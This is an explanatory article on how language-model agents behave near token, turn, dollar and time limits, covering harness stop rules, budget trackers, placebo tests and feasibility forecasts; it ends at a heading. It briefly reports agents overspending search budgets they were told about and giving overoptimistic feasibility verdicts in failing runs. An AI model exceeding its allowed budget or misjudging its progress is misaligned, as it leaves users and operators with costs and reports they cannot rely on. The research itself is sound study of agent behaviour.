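# How language-model agents behave as they approach token, step and spending limits

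## What limits do agents work under, and what happens at the limit?

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, works on a task by calling tools. It might search the web or run a command, read the result, and call more tools until it has finished. People use agents to repair software, research markets and run experiments, often without watching them. This process has no built-in limit, so developers set one in tokens, steps, money or time. Some runs reach the limit before the task is finished. The result the user gets then depends on how the agent behaved as it approached the limit and on how the limit works.

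### The loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle inside OpenAI's coding agent Codex. A surrounding program, the harness, sends the model the user's request and a list of tools. The model replies with either a message for the user or a tool call. If it calls a tool, the harness runs the tool, appends the output to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model. The run ends when the model replies with a message and no tool call.

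Anthropic gives a small example of the same loop, counting each pass through it as a turn. A user asks the agent to fix the failing tests in a file. On the first turn, the agent runs the tests and sees three failures. On the second, it reads two files. On the third, it edits one of them and runs the tests again, and all three pass. On the fourth, it writes a sentence to the user and stops. Bolin uses "turn" for everything between the user's message and the agent's reply, so a "turn limit" is ambiguous unless the definition is given.

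Models read and write text in tokens, which are on average somewhat shorter than an English word. The context window is the maximum number of tokens a model can take into account at once, including its own output. Every tool result adds to the conversation, and Bolin points out that an agent could fill the window by making hundreds of tool calls on a single request.

### Five kinds of limit

The narrowest limit applies to a single reply. The developer sets a maximum number of output tokens, and the provider stops the reply there, even if the model hasn't finished. According to Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback*, the reply is then labeled "max_tokens", and if the limit interrupted a tool call, the developer has to send the request again with a higher maximum. Reasoning models, which write hidden reasoning before they answer, can reach this limit before the user sees anything. OpenAI warns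 that a reply may end as "incomplete" with no visible text while the user still pays for the reasoning, and recommends that developers new to these models reserve at least 25,000 tokens for reasoning and output.

The context window limits the length of the whole conversation. Anthropic's *Context windows* lists it as one million tokens for the newer Claude models and 200,000 for the others. If the input alone is too long, the provider rejects the request; if a newer model fills the window while writing, the reply stops there. To avoid this, Codex and Claude Code both "compact" a long conversation by replacing older history with a summary, though Anthropic cautions that specific instructions from early on may be lost. A harness can also delete old tool results. Anthropic's *Managing context on the Claude Developer Platform* (September 2025) reports that, in a 100-turn web-search test, this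 let agents finish runs that would otherwise have filled the window, and reduced token use by 84%. Anthropic did not name the model. A good harness can therefore delay reaching this limit for a long time, but it can't do the same for a spending limit.

In the test-repair example, Anthropic notes that a cap of two turns stops the run after the agent has read the files but before it edits them. With a cap of three, the agent repairs the file and the tests pass, but no turn remains for the closing message, so the harness returns the error label "error_max_turns" and no final response.

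The clearest example of a spending limit is the dollar cap on Anthropic's managed agents, whose harness runs on Anthropic's platform. Anthropic's *Session budgets* explains that the platform keeps a running total, at list prices, of charges for tokens, web searches ($10 per thousand) and running time ($0.08 an hour). The platform compares this total with the cap before each request to the model. Once the total reaches the cap, the platform sends no more requests and the session goes idle with the stop reason "budget_reached". A request already under way still finishes, so a session with a 50-cent cap can pause at 53 cents.

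In *Budgets*, Avilla (2026) deliberately set a spending cap of $0.10, far too low for the task. The agent, which used Claude Sonnet 5 by default, had to write a brief on the market for observability platforms (software that monitors other software). The session paused at $0.12 after 11 tool calls, ten of them web searches, before the agent had written any of the brief or sent the user a message. Avilla then raised the cap to $5, and the session resumed without a new prompt and finished at $1.83.

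A time limit differs from the other four because an agent can miss a deadline without changing its behavior. *Late but Valuable* (Barazandeh, Lundell and Lugo-Martinez, 2026) simulated an automated laboratory where a model has to judge a sample before the next process step is due, and the system rejects the sample if the answer is late. The model made single decisions and did not loop through tools, but a deadline would apply to an agent in the same way. When the researchers raised the number of simultaneous requests from 8 to 56 on one graphics processor serving the open model Qwen3-8B, the share of reasoning answers that met a 45-second deadline fell from 79.2% to 1.4%.

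The names of these limits are often misleading. The agent harness in Docker's *Budget* has a setting called "max_tokens" too, but it counts input and output over the whole run. Its "max_time" setting counts only the time the agents spend working, so that a session does not expire while the user reads. It never interrupts a call in progress.

### Whether a limit exists, whether the agent knows, and whether anything enforces it

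Whether a limit is enforced and whether the model is told about it are separate questions, though the word "budget" can blur them. The provider enforces a context window on every Claude model, but Anthropic tells only Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 how much of it remains. Those two models receive the total at the start and an updated count after each tool call. In Avilla's run, the platform enforced a ten-cent cap that neither the standing instructions nor the request mentioned. The instructions told the agent to keep researching until it was confident that the brief was complete. A model can also be shown a limit that is not enforced, such as the token countdown in Anthropic's *Task budgets*.

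| Limit | Does the agent know? | Does anything stop the run? |
|---|---|---|
| Context window, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 | Yes, with a running count | Yes |
| Context window, other Claude models | No running count | Yes |
| Ten-cent cap in Avilla's run | No | Yes, between requests |
| Task budget | Yes, with a countdown | No |

A hard cap is a limit that the harness or provider enforces regardless of what the agent does. An advisory budget is a limit that the agent knows about and should respect, but that does not stop it. Without these distinctions, a result such as "agents do worse on small budgets" is hard to interpret, because it could mean that the agents planned badly or that they didn't know about the limit.

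The limit stated in the prompt can also differ from the one enforced. Barazandeh and colleagues collected answers from Claude Haiku 5.5 on 1,200 decisions with a prompt that allowed 60 seconds, then scored the same answers as if the deadline had been 2.1 seconds. On a scale where accepting a good sample scores about 1 and accepting a bad one about −1, the reasoning answers that missed the 2.1-second deadline were worth about 0.25 more than a rejection, and those that met it about 0.05 more. This measures the value lost to a short deadline that the model does not expect. In a separate experiment, the prompt stated the true deadline each time, and short deadlines still nearly eliminated the advantage of reasoning over answering directly.

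### What happens at a hard cap

Enforcement takes several forms, and a single run may meet more than one of them:

- The provider cuts the text where it stands, which is truncation in the strict sense. Half a tool call does not run, and half a report has no conclusion.
- The harness ends the run and returns an error. In Anthropic's harness the field for the final text exists only for successful runs, so a program that reads that field and nothing else will count the run as a failure.
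- The platform blocks new work but lets the agent's existing work settle. A managed session at its dollar cap still accepts the results of tool calls already under way, refuses new messages, and keeps its files and history.
- The system blocks further work but allows a last report. When an organisation reaches its monthly spend limit for Claude in workplace chat, Anthropic says, Claude stops and tells the requester in the thread that it could not finish. Whether to set budget aside for such a report is a design choice.
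- The harness asks for an answer at once. Researchers use this method in *Budget-Aware Anytime Reasoning with LLM-Synthesized Preference Data* (2026): they cut the model's reasoning at a chosen number of tokens and prompt the model again for a final answer based on what it has so far.
- The system carries out a preset action in place of the agent's, as the simulated laboratory does when it rejects a sample.

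The same behaviour can earn different scores under these rules. When the test-repair agent is capped at three turns, a grader that reruns the tests gives it full marks, but a program that waits for a closing message gets an error. Docker's evaluation tool records a budget stop in a separate field and leaves the pass or fail verdict alone, so a run can pass even though the budget stopped it. With a cap of two turns, both graders would give zero, although the agent has by then read the faulty code. A harness that asked for an answer at that point might get a useful diagnosis, and a session that merely pauses would lose only time. Avilla's agent had produced nothing at 12 cents and finished its brief at $1.83, which was possible only because the cap could be raised.

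A benchmark that reports a steep fall in performance under a tight budget has therefore measured the agent and the stopping rule together. The rule also affects which habits improve the score. For example, an agent that saves its last turn for a written report gains a great deal if the grader only reads reports, but wastes a chance to fix one more test if only tests count.

Simple averages mislead here as well. Suppose a model's answers are worth 0.2 on average over the fallback action, and half of them arrive in time. One would expect a delivered value of 0.1. But Barazandeh and colleagues show what happens if the model is slowest on the cases where its answer helps most. Let the punctual answers be worth 0.05 and the late ones 0.35: the average is still 0.2, and the delivered value is 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025, a quarter of the estimate. In general the estimate is too high by

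π · t · (1 − t) · (v_late − v_on),

where π is the share of answers that are valid, t is the share of valid answers that arrive on time, and v_late and v_on are the mean values of late and punctual answers. I would expect nothing special about seconds in this.

 A cap on tokens or turns should do the same damage wherever the longest runs are also the most valuable.

### Quality as a function of budget

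Degradation can be defined precisely using a curve q(b), the expected score of whatever the user has when a run with budget b ends. Degradation is graceful if q(b) falls a little for each small cut in b, and the curve has a cliff if q(b) drops to almost nothing within a narrow range of b. *BudgetBench* (2026) estimates such a curve for context limits. It fixes the model, the tasks and the rule for which parts of the history to keep, grades each task between 0 and 1, and calculates the mean score at each of several budgets.

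*Budget Internalization* (2026) reports measurements of two versions of Qwen3.5-4B solving mathematics problems under a cap on output tokens. One is the model as released, and the other was trained further under a fixed budget of 4,000 tokens.

| Cap on output tokens | 2k | 4k | 8k | 16k | 32k | 64k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy as released | 0% | 1.1% | 7.8% | 38.9% | 65.6% | 78.3% |
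| Accuracy after training at 4k | 17.2% | 35.9% | 44.3% | 47.6% | 48.2% | 48.2% |

At the 2,000-token cap, the released model wrote 2,000 tokens on average, so practically every reply ran into the cap, and none scored. When the cap was cut from 32,000 to 8,000 tokens, the released model's score fell by 58 percentage points and the retrained version's by only four. However, the retrained version's top score was 30 points lower. A score can hold steady under tighter caps because the model makes little use of a large budget, so the score itself matters as much as how quickly it falls.

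The average score can also change gradually with the budget when each individual run fails abruptly. Each of these problems is marked either right or wrong. Suppose that problem i needs c_i tokens, and that a run scores 0 if its budget is smaller than that and 1 otherwise. Then q(b) is the share of problems with c_i ≤ b, which rises smoothly if the problems vary in length. Someone with one task to finish could still score 0 because the budget was slightly too small. Partial credit within each task, or the spread of scores at each budget, can show whether individual runs degrade gradually or fail abruptly.

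Computer scientists studied this trade-off long before language models. A user can stop an anytime algorithm at any moment and still receive its best answer so far. For example, an anytime route planner first finds a valid route and then looks for shorter ones. It replaces a route only with a better one, so extra time never makes its answer worse. *Using Anytime Algorithms in Intelligent Systems* (Zilberstein, 1996) surveys how to control systems built from several such algorithms, for applications like real-time diagnosis and mobile robots, where finding the optimal answer takes too much computation.

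The agent loop does not require the agent to hold a usable answer at every step. Avilla's agent, for example, spent its first 12 cents entirely on gathering sources. A coding agent may even have worse code midway through a task than at the start, if a half-finished edit breaks tests that used to pass.

*Budget-Aware Anytime Reasoning with LLM-Synthesized Preference Data* applies the anytime idea to language models by cutting each of several reasoning traces at a series of checkpoints and requesting an answer at every one. It scores planning tasks, such as trip itineraries, by the fraction of constraints the plan satisfies, and mathematics and science questions by accuracy. The resulting curve shows how well the model can answer from unfinished reasoning when it is asked to. If a cap ended the same reasoning without that request, there might be no answer to grade.

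## Does it help to tell an agent how much is left?

An agent that cannot see its limit works the same way under a small budget as under a large one, until the harness stops it. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, using BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions that take persistent web research to answer. The agent, Gemini 2.5 Pro in a plain loop of reasoning and tool calls, could search the web and open pages, and the harness set a separate hard cap on each tool. With a cap of 30 the agent made 13.77 searches per question on average, and with a cap of 100 it made 14.24. It answered 10.5% of the questions correctly under the lower cap and 12.6% under the higher one.

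The flat search count partly follows from the design, though Liu and colleagues attribute it to a lack of "budget awareness". The agent wasn't told which cap applied, so its behavior could differ only on the 9% of questions where it reached the lower one. (Gemini 2.5 Flash, which searched about twice as often, reached the cap of 30 on 43%.) The more informative finding is that Gemini 2.5 Pro usually stopped on its own with most of its budget unspent, and usually with a wrong answer. Telling an agent how much is left could therefore warn it when it is about to run out, or show it when it is about to give up that it has enough left to continue.

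### The Budget Tracker

Liu and colleagues' remedy, the Budget Tracker, is a piece of text that a harness can add to an agent's prompts without training the model. Before the first step, the system prompt explains that each search query and each opened page costs one unit. It then gives advice for four levels of remaining budget:

| Budget left | What the agent should do | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
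| 70% or more | Send 3–5 varied queries at once, open up to 2–3 pages | Explore broadly |
| 30–70% | Send 2–3 precise queries, open 1–2 pages | Close the main gaps |
| 10–30% | Send one focused query, open at most one page | Check one critical fact or finish |
| Under 10%, or one tool used up | Make one cheap query or page visit, only if essential | Finish |

After every tool result, the harness appends a status block with the units used and left for each tool, and an instruction to make the best use of what remains. The prompt also requires the agent to justify each tool choice by its remaining budget. Suppose an agent starts with a batch of four queries. With a cap of 10, it has six left, or 60%, and should narrow its search. With a cap of 100, it has 96% left, and even after Gemini's usual 14 searches it would still be in the top budget level.

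The prompt instructs the agent to answer "None" if it is still uncertain when it can no longer use a tool. On these benchmarks, "None" scores the same as a wrong answer, so the agent loses the chance to score with a correct guess. The rule suits users who prefer no answer to a wrong one. *JET* (2026) reuses the tracker for questions about code repositories, with much the same advice on searching, but instructs the agent to give its best answer instead of "None".

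Liu and colleagues tested the tracker with a cap of 100 per tool on BrowseComp, on a Chinese counterpart with 289 questions, and on 200 questions from Humanity's Last Exam that require search. Each cell below gives the percent accuracy without the tracker, then with it, averaged over three runs.

| Model | BrowseComp | BrowseComp-ZH | HLE-Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 12.6 ± 1.2 → 14.6 ± 1.2 | 31.5 ± 1.5 → 32.9 ± 0.5 | 20.5 ± 0.5 → 21.8 ± 1.0 |
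| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9.7 ± 0.5 → 10.7 ± 0.2 | 26.5 ± 0.7 → 28.7 ± 1.7 | 14.7 ± 1.1 → 17.3 ± 2.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.2 ± 0.6 → 14.0 ± 0.5 | 29.1 ± 1.7 → 31.1 ± 1.2 | 20.5 ± 0.5 → 23.0 ± 0.5 |

The gains are small, between 1.0 and 2.6 percentage points, and the error ranges overlap in six of the nine comparisons. But all nine show a gain with the tracker, which is stronger evidence than any one of them alone. Gemini 2.5 Pro never reached the cap of 100 on BrowseComp without the tracker, so its improvement there cannot come from rationing a scarce resource.

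Liu and colleagues also compared the agent with the tracker and a cap of 10 to the plain agent with a cap of 100. Accuracy was about equal, at 12.8% and 12.6%, but the agent with the tracker made 40% fewer searches and cost 31% less (6.8 cents per question against 9.9). The plain agent with a cap of 10 cost even less, at 5.2 cents. It made 7.87 searches, against 8.48 with the tracker, opened about half as many pages and scored 10.3%. So at the same cap, the tracker led the agent to spend more, and accuracy was 2.5 points higher.

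The effect was much larger where the cap was tight. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repair tasks, Gemini 3 Flash with a cap of 50 tool calls solved 36.8% of the tasks without the tracker and 55.4% with it, using about 46 calls either way. Raising the cap to 60 without the tracker brought the score to 53.2%, slightly less than adding the tracker did. A coding agent that does not know it is near the cap may run out of calls halfway through a repair, or before submitting one that already works. That would explain the size of the gain, although Liu and colleagues do not break it down.

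The results of their customer-service test are harder to explain by scarcity. Gemini 2.5 Flash handled 114 simulated retail requests. Without the tracker, its results were identical under caps of 30 and 50 calls because it needed fewer than seven on average. Adding the tracker under the 50-call cap raised its average success rate from 59.0% to 63.2%, and the share of tasks it solved in all four attempts from 26.3% to 36.0%. The improvement could have come from telling the agent that it had plenty of calls left, or from something else in the added text.

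### Adding a planner and a verifier

A harness can also wait to mention the remaining budget until the agent tries to stop. Liu and colleagues borrowed this idea from budget forcing, which makes a model reason for longer than it chose to. Whenever the agent proposed an answer, the harness replied "Wait, you still have remaining tool budget" and asked it to explore other sources, until the agent had declined five times in a row to use a tool. The message helped the plain agent up to a ceiling, and an agent that also had the tracker kept improving beyond it. Both agents were informed that budget remained, but only the one with the tracker also received the amount and the advice.

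The full system, BATS (Budget Aware Test-time Scaling), builds a procedure around the count:

1. The agent sorts the clues in the question. Broad clues can produce candidates, and narrow ones are better kept for checking a candidate.
2. It keeps a branching checklist of steps, marks each as pending, done, failed or partial, and records what each one cost. Failed steps stay on the list so that the agent does not repeat them.
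3. When it proposes an answer, a verifier compares the answer with every condition in the question and marks each condition satisfied, contradicted or unverifiable.
4. The verifier accepts the answer, continues on the same path, or abandons the path. It continues only if the path looks promising and enough budget remains to correct it.
5. After accepting an answer or abandoning a path, the system writes a summary and starts a new attempt with what is left. When either tool's budget runs out, a model acting as judge picks the best verified answer.

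With Gemini 2.5 Pro and a cap of 100 per tool, BATS scored 24.6% on BrowseComp, 46.0% on the Chinese set and 27.0% on HLE-Search. The plain agent scored 12.6% on BrowseComp. Adding only the tracker raised this to 14.6%, two of the twelve points that BATS gained overall. Planning and verification raised it to 18.7% when the run stopped at the first accepted answer, and using the unused budget for further attempts raised it to 24.6%.

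To see which module mattered, Liu and colleagues removed them from the version that stops at the first accepted answer:

| Version | BrowseComp | BrowseComp-ZH | HLE-Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner and verifier | 18.7% | 39.1% | 23.0% |
| No planner | 17.0% | 34.6% | 20.0% |
| No verifier | 15.4% | 37.7% | 22.0% |
| Neither | 14.6% | 32.9% | 21.5% |

The verifier contributed more on BrowseComp and the planner more on the Chinese questions. On HLE-Search, removing both hurt performance less than removing the planner alone, so with 200 questions the noise is probably as large as the effect.

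BATS also cost about eleven times as much as the plain agent on BrowseComp, averaging 87 searches and $1.10 per question. In a fairer comparison, on a subset of 200 questions, it still beat a majority vote over several plain runs with the same total cost. On the Chinese set, a single BATS attempt reached 37% accuracy for about $0.23, while majority voting needed more than $0.50. Extra spending therefore doesn't fully explain the gains, but BATS is mostly a set of rules about what to do with a budget.

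### The number, the advice or just the extra text

The Budget Tracker gives the agent a count and tells it how to behave at each level. Liu and colleagues did not test the count alone, so their results cannot separate its effect from that of the instructions. Developers have copied the idea anyway. *W&D* (2026) adds a countdown to a research agent, citing earlier gains from such prompts. *Thinking Before Thinking* (2026) reports the count each time the agent uses another tenth of its allowance and, at nine tenths, tells it to finish.

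*Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?* (Nabi, Ul Alam and colleagues, 2026) used a placebo to isolate the effect of telling a model its budget. The main experiment ran Qwen3-Coder-30B on 136 short Python programs, each with a bug. On every turn, the model wrote a complete new version of the program and received the number of hidden tests that version passed. The cap was 1,532 tokens, enough for about two attempts. In one group of runs, a sentence in the prompt stated this budget. The placebo group had the same cap, but its prompt had an irrelevant sentence of similar length, which said that the task belonged to a batch of program-repair evaluations. Each condition had 544 runs.

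| Condition | Programs repaired | Tokens per run |
|---|---|---|
| No cap, no sentence | 73.5% | 10,088 |
| Budget stated but not enforced | 76.5% | 9,281 |
| Cap enforced, no sentence | 53.5% | 630 |
| Cap enforced, irrelevant sentence | 60.7% | 602 |
| Cap enforced and stated | 57.9% | 609 |

The success rate was 4.4 points higher when agents were told the cap, and 7.2 points higher when they were given the irrelevant sentence, than when they were given neither. Stating the cap therefore changed the success rate by −2.8 points relative to the irrelevant sentence, with a 95% confidence interval from −6.2 to +0.7. Under a tighter cap, with room for about one attempt, the difference was −4.2 points (−8.1 to −0.2). Nabi and colleagues also tried a countdown on every turn, an instruction to plan within the budget, and a warning that the attempt would end at the cap, but none of these did better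 than neutral text.

Stating a budget in the prompt without enforcing it reduced the model's token use only slightly. With a stated budget of 1,532 tokens, runs used six times that on average, 8% less than runs with no budget.

However, this experiment gave the model little room to respond. It rewrote one short program every turn, so with one attempt left it could hardly use that attempt differently, whereas a search agent can choose between five broad queries and one narrow one. The result still casts doubt on the smaller gains from the Budget Tracker, because the plain agent got no text of equal length in place of the tracker's instructions. A seven-point placebo effect would be more than enough to explain the gains of one to three points on search questions, though the 18.6-point gain on software repair is harder to explain this way.

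### Seconds, turns and urgency

*Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar, 2026) reports a case where telling agents only the time left, without advice, did help. Two copies of a model played a hiring manager and a job candidate and bargained over several contract terms, such as salary and start date. They had 240, 300 or 360 seconds. Each message used up time as if someone were speaking it at 150 words a minute, and the prompts explained this rule. In the control condition, the agents learned the total time only at the start. In the other condition, every message also came with a note such as "137 seconds left".

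With GPT-5.1-chat-latest, 97 of 300 negotiations ended in a deal with the countdown, compared with 12 of 300 in the control condition. Negotiations in both conditions were about the same length in words, and the offers were worth about the same, but agents with the countdown accepted more of them. For an offer of a given value under a given deadline, the odds of acceptance were 6.4 times as high. The countdown also helped when the researchers removed the simulated speaking time. With a 30-second limit, the share of negotiations ending in a deal rose from 1% to 84%.

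The agents could negotiate well. When the limit was a number of messages, from five to nine, they reached a deal in 98% to 100% of runs. The timed negotiations in the control condition averaged 6.7 messages, which was enough to reach an agreement, but the agents kept bargaining until time ran out.

Sehgal and colleagues then replaced the countdown with a fixed cue on every turn, which said that the deadline was approaching and that the agent should act with urgency. This cue produced more deals than the countdown, even though it carried no information about the time left. That suggests that agents with a countdown often saw the number but didn't respond to it by settling. Repeating the total time on every turn helped much less. It raised GPT-4.1 from 40.0% to 47.3%, compared with 68.0% with the countdown, and did not help GPT-5-mini.

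This result doesn't show that agents need constant hurrying. The study measured whether the parties closed a deal, and accepting early is rarely a mistake when only a few messages are available. A research agent given the same countdown might stop with most of its budget unused, and some agents already rush when they believe the end is near. The countdown's benefit also varied, and was statistically significant in five of the ten model configurations tested. Qwen3-8B with reasoning turned off closed 31% of deals in the control condition and 32% with the countdown. Claude Sonnet 4.5 closed almost none in either condition, but it may not have been able to reach a deal at all, so its results are weak evidence of how well it tracks time.

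### Leaving the agent to work out what remains

In the control condition, the agents had enough information to calculate the remaining time. The average message there was 93 words long, which takes 37 seconds at 150 words a minute. Sehgal and colleagues later instructed three models to estimate the remaining time before every move. The table shows the share of negotiations that ended in a deal. Each cell covers 300 negotiations.

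| Condition | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5.1-chat-latest | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total time stated once | 43.3% | 1.7% | 16.3% |
| Instructed to keep track | 55.7% | 35.7% | 14.3% |
| Remaining time shown | 70.3% | 23.7% | 35.3% |

GPT-5.1 did better when it estimated the remaining time than when it was shown it, perhaps because the instruction to estimate made the model consider the deadline just before it decided. GPT-5-mini did slightly worse when it estimated the time than with no help. A developer could not have predicted this difference from the models' other results. Showing the remaining time was the only one of these methods that helped all three models.

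Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *To Call or Not to Call*, made a similar comparison for tool calls. A model answered 500 questions about people, places and products one at a time, and decided for each whether to pay for a web search. It had $10,000 for the whole set, and the researchers varied the price of a search. Both versions of the prompt stated the price, the total, the number of questions answered and the number of searches made so far. The explicit version added how many searches remained. The implicit version left the model to calculate this as

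⌊(10,000 − X · n) / X⌋,

where X is the price of a search and n the number already made. At $50 a search, for example, the budget covers 200 searches, and after 60 of them the model can afford 140 more.

With the implicit prompt, all the models failed to control their spending. With the explicit prompt, most of them searched less as the price rose, but they still systematically went over budget. Qwen3-30B-A3B stayed closest to its limit, followed by GPT-OSS-120B. Gemma 3 27B often overspent even at prices above $50, and Llama 3.2 3B and Mistral Small 3.1 24B hardly reacted to the price. Doing the subtraction for the model therefore helped, but the harness would still have to enforce the limit.

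The models were also poor at choosing which questions to search on. Wu and colleagues counted a model's searches in order until they reached the budget, then compared those questions with the ones where a search would have improved the answer most. The match was weak and got worse as the budget grew. This standard is severe, since it uses hindsight and the model had not yet seen the later questions. But most models gained slightly more from searching when the prompt left out the cost information, and for Llama and Mistral the difference was large.

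A small classifier did somewhat better. It uses the model's internal activations to predict which questions the model cannot answer unaided, and allocates the available searches to those. With enough searches for 40% of the questions, it raised Gemma 3 27B's factual accuracy score from 0.67 to 0.71, but with enough for 20%, it lowered GPT-OSS-120B's score from 0.68 to 0.66. Unlike the model, the classifier had the advantage of being able to rank all 500 questions before using any searches.

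### Training an agent to watch the clock

Time limits add a difficulty that token and call limits don't, because the agent controls only part of how long a run takes. The total includes both the model's writing time and its tools' running time. *Timely Machine* (Ma, Li et al., 2026) shows that the best way to use a given number of seconds depends on how they divide between the two. In a text adventure game whose actions took no time, an 8-billion-parameter model beat a 32-billion-parameter one given the same 50 to 120 seconds, because it could make more moves. When each action took about 50 seconds, both models made a similar number of moves and the larger one won. An agent with 100 seconds left therefore can't plan well unless it also knows how long its next action will take.

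Ma and colleagues state the time limit in the prompt and provide a timer that the agent can check to see how many seconds have elapsed. On reasoning problems, they set the limit at three quarters of the time the model had taken without a limit, and counted late answers as wrong. Many models ignored the timer. Qwen3-14B used it on 10% of the problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, and finished 30% of them on time. Using the timer was not enough to ensure that a model met the limit. DeepSeek-V3.2 used it on every AIME problem but finished only 33% on time.

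The researchers then trained Qwen3-8B in two stages. In the first, the model imitated a million worked examples in which a larger model used the timer and kept to its limit. In the second, called Timely-RL, it practiced on its own and received a reward that depended on its time t, the limit T and the score r for a correct answer:

- 0 if the answer was late;
- a small fixed reward, r_f, if it was on time but wrong;
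- r_f + r + λ · sin(πt / 2T) if it was on time and right.

The last term rewards the model for using the time available, and λ sets the size of that reward. The sine is 0.71 at half the limit and 0.99 at nine tenths, so thinking for longer raises the reward, but using the last tenth of the time adds almost nothing, and a model that finishes late loses the whole reward.

| Training of Qwen3-8B | AIME, on time | GPQA, on time | MATH, on time |
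|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.0% | 36.0% | 48.0% |
| Imitation | 46.7% | 48.0% | 56.0% |
| Imitation, then practice without time limits | 33.3% | 46.0% | 48.0% |
| Imitation, then Timely-RL | 53.3% | 52.0% | 56.0% |

Most of the improvement came from the examples. Ordinary training that rewarded correct answers and ignored time removed much of it, so a model that has learned to finish on time may stop doing so if a developer trains it for something else. On-time completion also improved more than accuracy. With full training, the share of AIME problems the model finished on time rose by 23 percentage points, and the share it solved rose by 7. The fully trained model also scored far higher than the original in text adventures, but all four test games were among the 16 it had trained on.

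### When the number is enough

*Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (Lamb, Golinski and colleagues, 2026) compares agents that received the same budget information but different training. The agents, Qwen3.5 models with 4 and 9 billion parameters, completed everyday digital tasks by writing code over many turns, and saw their total and remaining budget at every turn. The untrained models struggled to complete tasks within budget. Models trained to complete the tasks without a penalty for overspending did substantially worse within budget than models that lost reward when they overspent. The penalized models also adjusted to budgets that had not occurred in training. For small models at least, showing the remaining budget was not enough without training that gave them a reason to stay within it.

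The evidence suggests that a count helps when an agent already has a good move available and needs to know that it is time to make it. GPT-5.1 already had an acceptable offer. A coding agent near its cap may have a repair it hasn't submitted. That is one reason to expect the tracker's large gain on SWE-bench to hold up in a placebo test, though nobody has run one. In Nabi and colleagues' experiment, there was no better move to make, and the count did not help.

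An agent also needs a policy when knowing how much is left doesn't settle how to use it. Wu and colleagues' models could read that 140 searches remained, but they couldn't determine from that number alone which of the next 300 questions deserved one. With 86 searches left, Gemini 2.5 Pro still had to choose between checking its answer again and trying another line of inquiry, and BATS gained most from supplying a procedure for that choice. For a large model, instructions in the prompt may be enough. The small models in these experiments mostly needed training or an outside controller, and all of them needed a hard cap if the limit mattered.

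The unit used for the limit also affects performance. GPT-5.1 closed 32% of its deals when it could see how many seconds remained, and at least 98% when its limit was a number of messages. The comparison is not exact, because writing a long message uses up more of a time limit but not of a message limit. Still, an agent's decisions are about whether to send another message or make another call, so a harness that can estimate how many of those remain should report that number alongside the seconds or tokens.

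## Can agents tell that they will not finish?

To decide whether to continue, an agent needs to know how much budget remains and how much more the task will take. With 40,000 tokens left, it should continue if a repair will take another 20,000, but stop, shrink the task or ask for more tokens if the repair will take 100,000. The harness can report the remaining budget, but nobody knows how much more the task will take until the run is over, so the agent has to forecast it. Current models tend to underestimate what they need, and when a run is going to fail, they usually realize this late.

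### How BAGEN tests a forecast

Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *BAGEN*, tested this ability by recording an agent as it worked on a task. They then returned to each turn except the last, showed the same model the conversation up to that point with a summary of what it had used, and asked how much more the task would take. The model could answer with a range, such as 800 to 1,200 tokens, or with "impossible" if it judged that the run could no longer succeed within the budget. A run of ten turns yields nine forecasts, and the recording contains the true answer to each. Asking during the original run would have used up tokens on forecasting and mixed them with the tokens used for the task.

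For runs that succeeded, the score of a range from L to H depends on the true remaining cost R:

S = max(0, 1 − (H − L) / R) if L ≤ R ≤ H, and S = 0 otherwise.

The range must contain the number of tokens the run still needs (coverage), and a narrower range scores higher (tightness). Suppose the run needs 1,000 more tokens. A forecast of 800 to 1,200 is 400 tokens wide and scores 0.6, while a forecast of 950 to 1,050 scores 0.9. A forecast of 300 to 700 is also 400 tokens wide but scores 0 because it misses the true number. A forecast of 500 to 1,500 contains the true number but scores 0 because it is too wide. A forecast of "impossible" also scores 0, because the run succeeded. The score treats forecasts that are too high and too low the same way, although only a low one would leave an agent without enough tokens to finish.

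| Environment | Task | Budget |
|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | Push two boxes onto targets on a grid, where a wrong push can be irreversible | 2,500 tokens |
| Search-R1 | Answer questions that take several searches | 3,500 tokens |
| SWE-bench | Repair software in response to a bug report | Up to 160 turns, with forecasts in tokens |
| Warehouse | Run a simulated electronics distributor for about five months | Money, weeks and storage space |

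The models were Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3-235B, GPT-5.2 Instant, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each model had 64 recorded runs on SWE-bench and 128 in each of the other environments. All five ran with reasoning off or set low, so the results may understate what they can do.

### Low forecasts and late alarms

In all 20 combinations of model and environment, the models guessed too low more often than too high, and this held at every stage of the run. (One caption in the appendix weakens this to "most".) The ranges seldom contained the true cost. On SWE-bench, 44.3% of GPT-5.2's ranges contained it, the highest share there, compared with 30.3% for Opus and 6.5% for Qwen. The highest share in any environment was Gemini's 50.2% on Warehouse.

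The verdicts were also too optimistic. In runs that ended in failure, the models still called the task feasible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. That share dropped sharply only in the last fifth of the run, when predicting failure takes little insight. If a model can see that it has used 2,300 of 2,500 tokens and the boxes are nowhere near their targets, the token count is nearly enough to show that it won't finish.

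More evidence from the run did not reliably improve a model's judgment. Lin and colleagues scored the verdicts with a measure that gives "feasible" and "impossible" equal weight. On Sokoban, Gemini scored 40.0% on its first verdict in each run and 61.9% over all its verdicts. On SWE-bench, Qwen scored lower over all its verdicts (35.1%) than on its first verdict in each run (47.6%).

Opus repaired the most software (71.9% of the tasks), but Gemini gave the most accurate verdicts on those tasks and GPT-5.2 gave the most accurate ranges. Lin and colleagues report a correlation of about 0.35, but in different places they attribute it to three different pairs of measures: task success and accurate ranges, task success and accurate verdicts, and accurate ranges and accurate verdicts. Their published results fit the last pair, which has a correlation of 0.33. The other two correlations are both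 near 0.45 across the 15 combinations that have a success rate. The rankings do differ, but with so few data points the true relationship could be anywhere from absent to strong, so the 0.35 figure is not a reliable estimate.

### Forecasting the cost of a coding task

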